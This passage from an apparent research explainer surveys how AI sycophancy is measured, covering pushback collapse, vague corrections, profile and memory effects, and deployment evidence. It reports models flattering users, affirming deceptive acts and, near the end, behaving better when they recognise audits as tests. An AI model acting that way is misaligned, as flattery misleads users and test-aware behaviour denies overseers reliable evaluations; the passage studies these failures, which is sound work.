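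If that's right, a protocol that rewarded holding a correct position could help models resist pressure on facts, as harmlessness training has helped them resist it on stereotypes. However, the researchers didn't vary the training to test this. The models were also more likely to state the correct position at the start when the request was unethical. The researchers counted a model as collapsing only if it had first shown it knew the right answer, but a model may still be more confident in some of those answers than in others.

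#### Corrections that users may miss

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a model the neutral question "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11% of answers, while asserting a false counter-claim changed 15 to 34%. Not every change made an answer worse, and false counter-claims turned right answers into wrong ones at a somewhat lower rate of 13 to 27.5%.

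Counting changed answers also misses corrections that are too unclear to be useful. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that models often obscured their pushback with affirmative phrases and indirect wording. The phrasing was related to how well the pushback corrected people's beliefs. Suppose a saver expects to reach a goal in ten years, but it will take 14. A reply that opens with "Great plan!" and mentions the 14 years in its last line might pass a test for accuracy but leave the saver still expecting the money in ten.

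### Personal advice in real conversations

Most of these tests rely on questions with known answers, but people also ask assistants about their marriages and faith. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

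The classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. This captures what users asked in real conversations, unlike a laboratory test. But the classifier could not independently check who was right. In a quarrel between partners, it had only one partner's account, as Claude did, and a religious belief may not be a mistake to correct. The high sycophancy rates in these two areas could partly reflect how difficult they are to judge.

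Researchers can also measure sycophancy by comparing models with people. In the Science paper discussed earlier, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or breaking the law. The 49% is a relative increase, so if people had affirmed 40% of the actions, the models would have affirmed about 60%.

In a June 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" in its Sonnet 5 model compared with Sonnet 4.6. It adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, apparently meaning replies that dampen a user's enthusiasm too much. Tracking these alongside sycophancy helps catch the opposite error.

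### User profiles and memory

Many assistants now keep notes about their users and add them to each new conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects agreement in 14 models, using the invented users in their SycoDrift set. Each model answered the same message preceded by different material, including user profiles and long conversations. A "matched" profile was one paragraph describing the invented user the researchers had written the message for. The long conversations were each about 32,000 tokens (word fragments).

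| Material placed before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Matched profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Matched profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation that reveals a person's character, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
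| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

The profile increased agreement most when it came directly before the message. The controls make it unlikely that extra text alone caused this, since neither the technical conversation nor somebody else's profile increased agreement much. Conversations that revealed a person's character did increase it, even when that person was not the user. Any social context may therefore make a model somewhat more agreeable.

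All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was about 7 points at both medium and high stakes. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to correction and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

These figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, where an assistant's notes may be sparse or wrong. The messages were also designed to tempt a model into agreeing. The models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than systems such as GPT-6 Astra.

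A Global Witness investigation, reported by The Nerve, found that chatbots served climate-denial content to users who had expressed doubts about vaccines and Covid-19. The investigation used only two personas, so it doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI also noticed in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

The profile experiment used the same model throughout and changed only its input text. Some of the pressure to agree therefore arises after training, when a feedback protocol has no direct effect. The model presumably learned during training to respond to profiles this way, but raters who never see a profile cannot discourage it.

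A developer could give them that chance by including profiles in some rating tasks. Raters would compare replies to the saver with and without a note that the saver is anxious about money and hopes to retire in ten years. The tone might reasonably differ, but both replies should give 14 years as the answer. If the note instead mentions the yearly $30 deposits, the answer should change to ten years, so raters can't simply reward replies that ignore the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently or leaving them out when a question calls for factual correction, which would not involve raters.

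### What deployed behaviour reveals about a protocol

When a released assistant endorses users' mistakes, its training as a whole failed to prevent this, but it's much harder to tell which part was at fault. OpenAI's April update combined changes to feedback, memory and data, and the rollback removed them all at once. The improvement that followed therefore doesn't prove that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were responsible, and OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

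To separate the effects of three training changes completely, a developer would need to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and test them all on the same messages. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, and they seldom know what instructions the raters had, how much each reward counted or which example answers the developer used. The improvement in Sonnet 5 could have come from better raters, different examples, a new AI judge or more reliable knowledge. Comparing assistants from rival companies is even less informative, because they differ in all of these ways.

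Outside researchers can run controlled experiments on anything they can change themselves, such as a user profile or the warmth of the examples used to retrain an open model. Only the developer of a commercial assistant can run such experiments on the assistant's feedback protocol.

A further difficulty is that models can recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's audits of its Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure was 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

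The same thing could happen in a sycophancy test, although those audits weren't specifically about sycophancy. A model that corrects mistakes more readily when it identifies a conversation as a likely test will look better in the laboratory than in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that observing no failures in its own alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

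A developer could avoid several of these problems with a different kind of A/B test. It would train two versions of an assistant that differ only in one part of the feedback protocol, such as whether raters saw a worked calculation, and assign users to them at random. Independent graders would then find conversations in which a user made a checkable claim, and record how each version handled true and false claims. OpenAI could already give a new version to a small group of users in April 2025, but it judged the result largely by whether they liked it.
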